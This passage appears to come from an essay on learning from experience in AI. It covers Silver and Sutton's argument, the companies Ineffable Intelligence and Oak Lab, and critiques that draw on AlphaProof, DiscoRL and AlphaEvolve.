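Silver and Sutton returned to the argument in April 2025 in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They accept that training on human data gave models broad abilities, but they expect progress from this method to slow because models have already used most of the good data and can't learn from it what no person knows. They think the next agents will learn mostly from their own actions. Such an agent would have a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas today's assistants handle short conversations. It would use sensors and software as well as text, earn rewards from measurable results in the world, and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought.

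Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, which was trained on about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million of its own. Because AlphaProof also needed pretraining, it is better evidence for adding experience to human data than for replacing that data. It also relied on an automatic proof checker. Most of the tasks Silver and Sutton have in mind, such as improving someone's health, have no such checker, and their results may take months to appear.

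Silver then left DeepMind to pursue the idea at *Ineffable Intelligence*, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes its aim as building "superlearners" through reinforcement learning on Nvidia's newest graphics processors. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that in September the company was worth $5 billion and had recruited six senior people as "cofounders". Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, notes that none of the six founded the company. They include Lasse Espeholt, who led the work on IMPALA, Wojciech Czarnecki of the AlphaStar team, and Junhyuk Oh, who led DiscoRL.

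Sutton took a different approach in July 2026, when he and his former student Khurram Javed announced *Oak Lab*, a start-up in Toronto. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, Sutton calls current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wants to rework it from the foundations. His long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. An Nvidia H100, a graphics processor widely used to train language models, draws up to 700 watts.

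The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture* reports that Oak Lab's algorithms are meant to learn without storing or replaying data. That would rule out the replay buffer, which DQN and most data-efficient agents since have used. Sutton and Javed justify this with what they call the *big world hypothesis*, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

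By early October 2026, neither company was known to have published an agent that tests its central claim. Oak Lab was still in its earliest stages in July, according to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026). The evidence so far comes from earlier research by the companies' founders and recruits. DiscoRL showed that a computer can discover a better learning rule than people had designed, though mainly in games. Sutton co-wrote the study of continual backpropagation and now says the ideas behind it could also cure catastrophic forgetting, but the published experiments mainly tested whether networks could keep learning, not whether they kept old skills.

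Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI can't make real discoveries because it imitates and can't evaluate its own output. That is a fair criticism of a model trained only to predict text, but developers now routinely combine such models with a way to evaluate their output. AlphaEvolve found a faster way to multiply matrices by running and scoring programs its language models wrote.

This is also the main commercial argument against both companies. If experience is as valuable as Silver and Sutton believe, the developers of language models can add it to systems that already have everyday knowledge, such as what a key is for. An agent without that knowledge has to learn it from reward, which was too slow in Universe, or find a much faster way to learn. AlphaGo Zero is the best argument for starting without prior knowledge, but it could play millions of games of Go in a few days, and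 no computer can yet simulate the everyday world like that.
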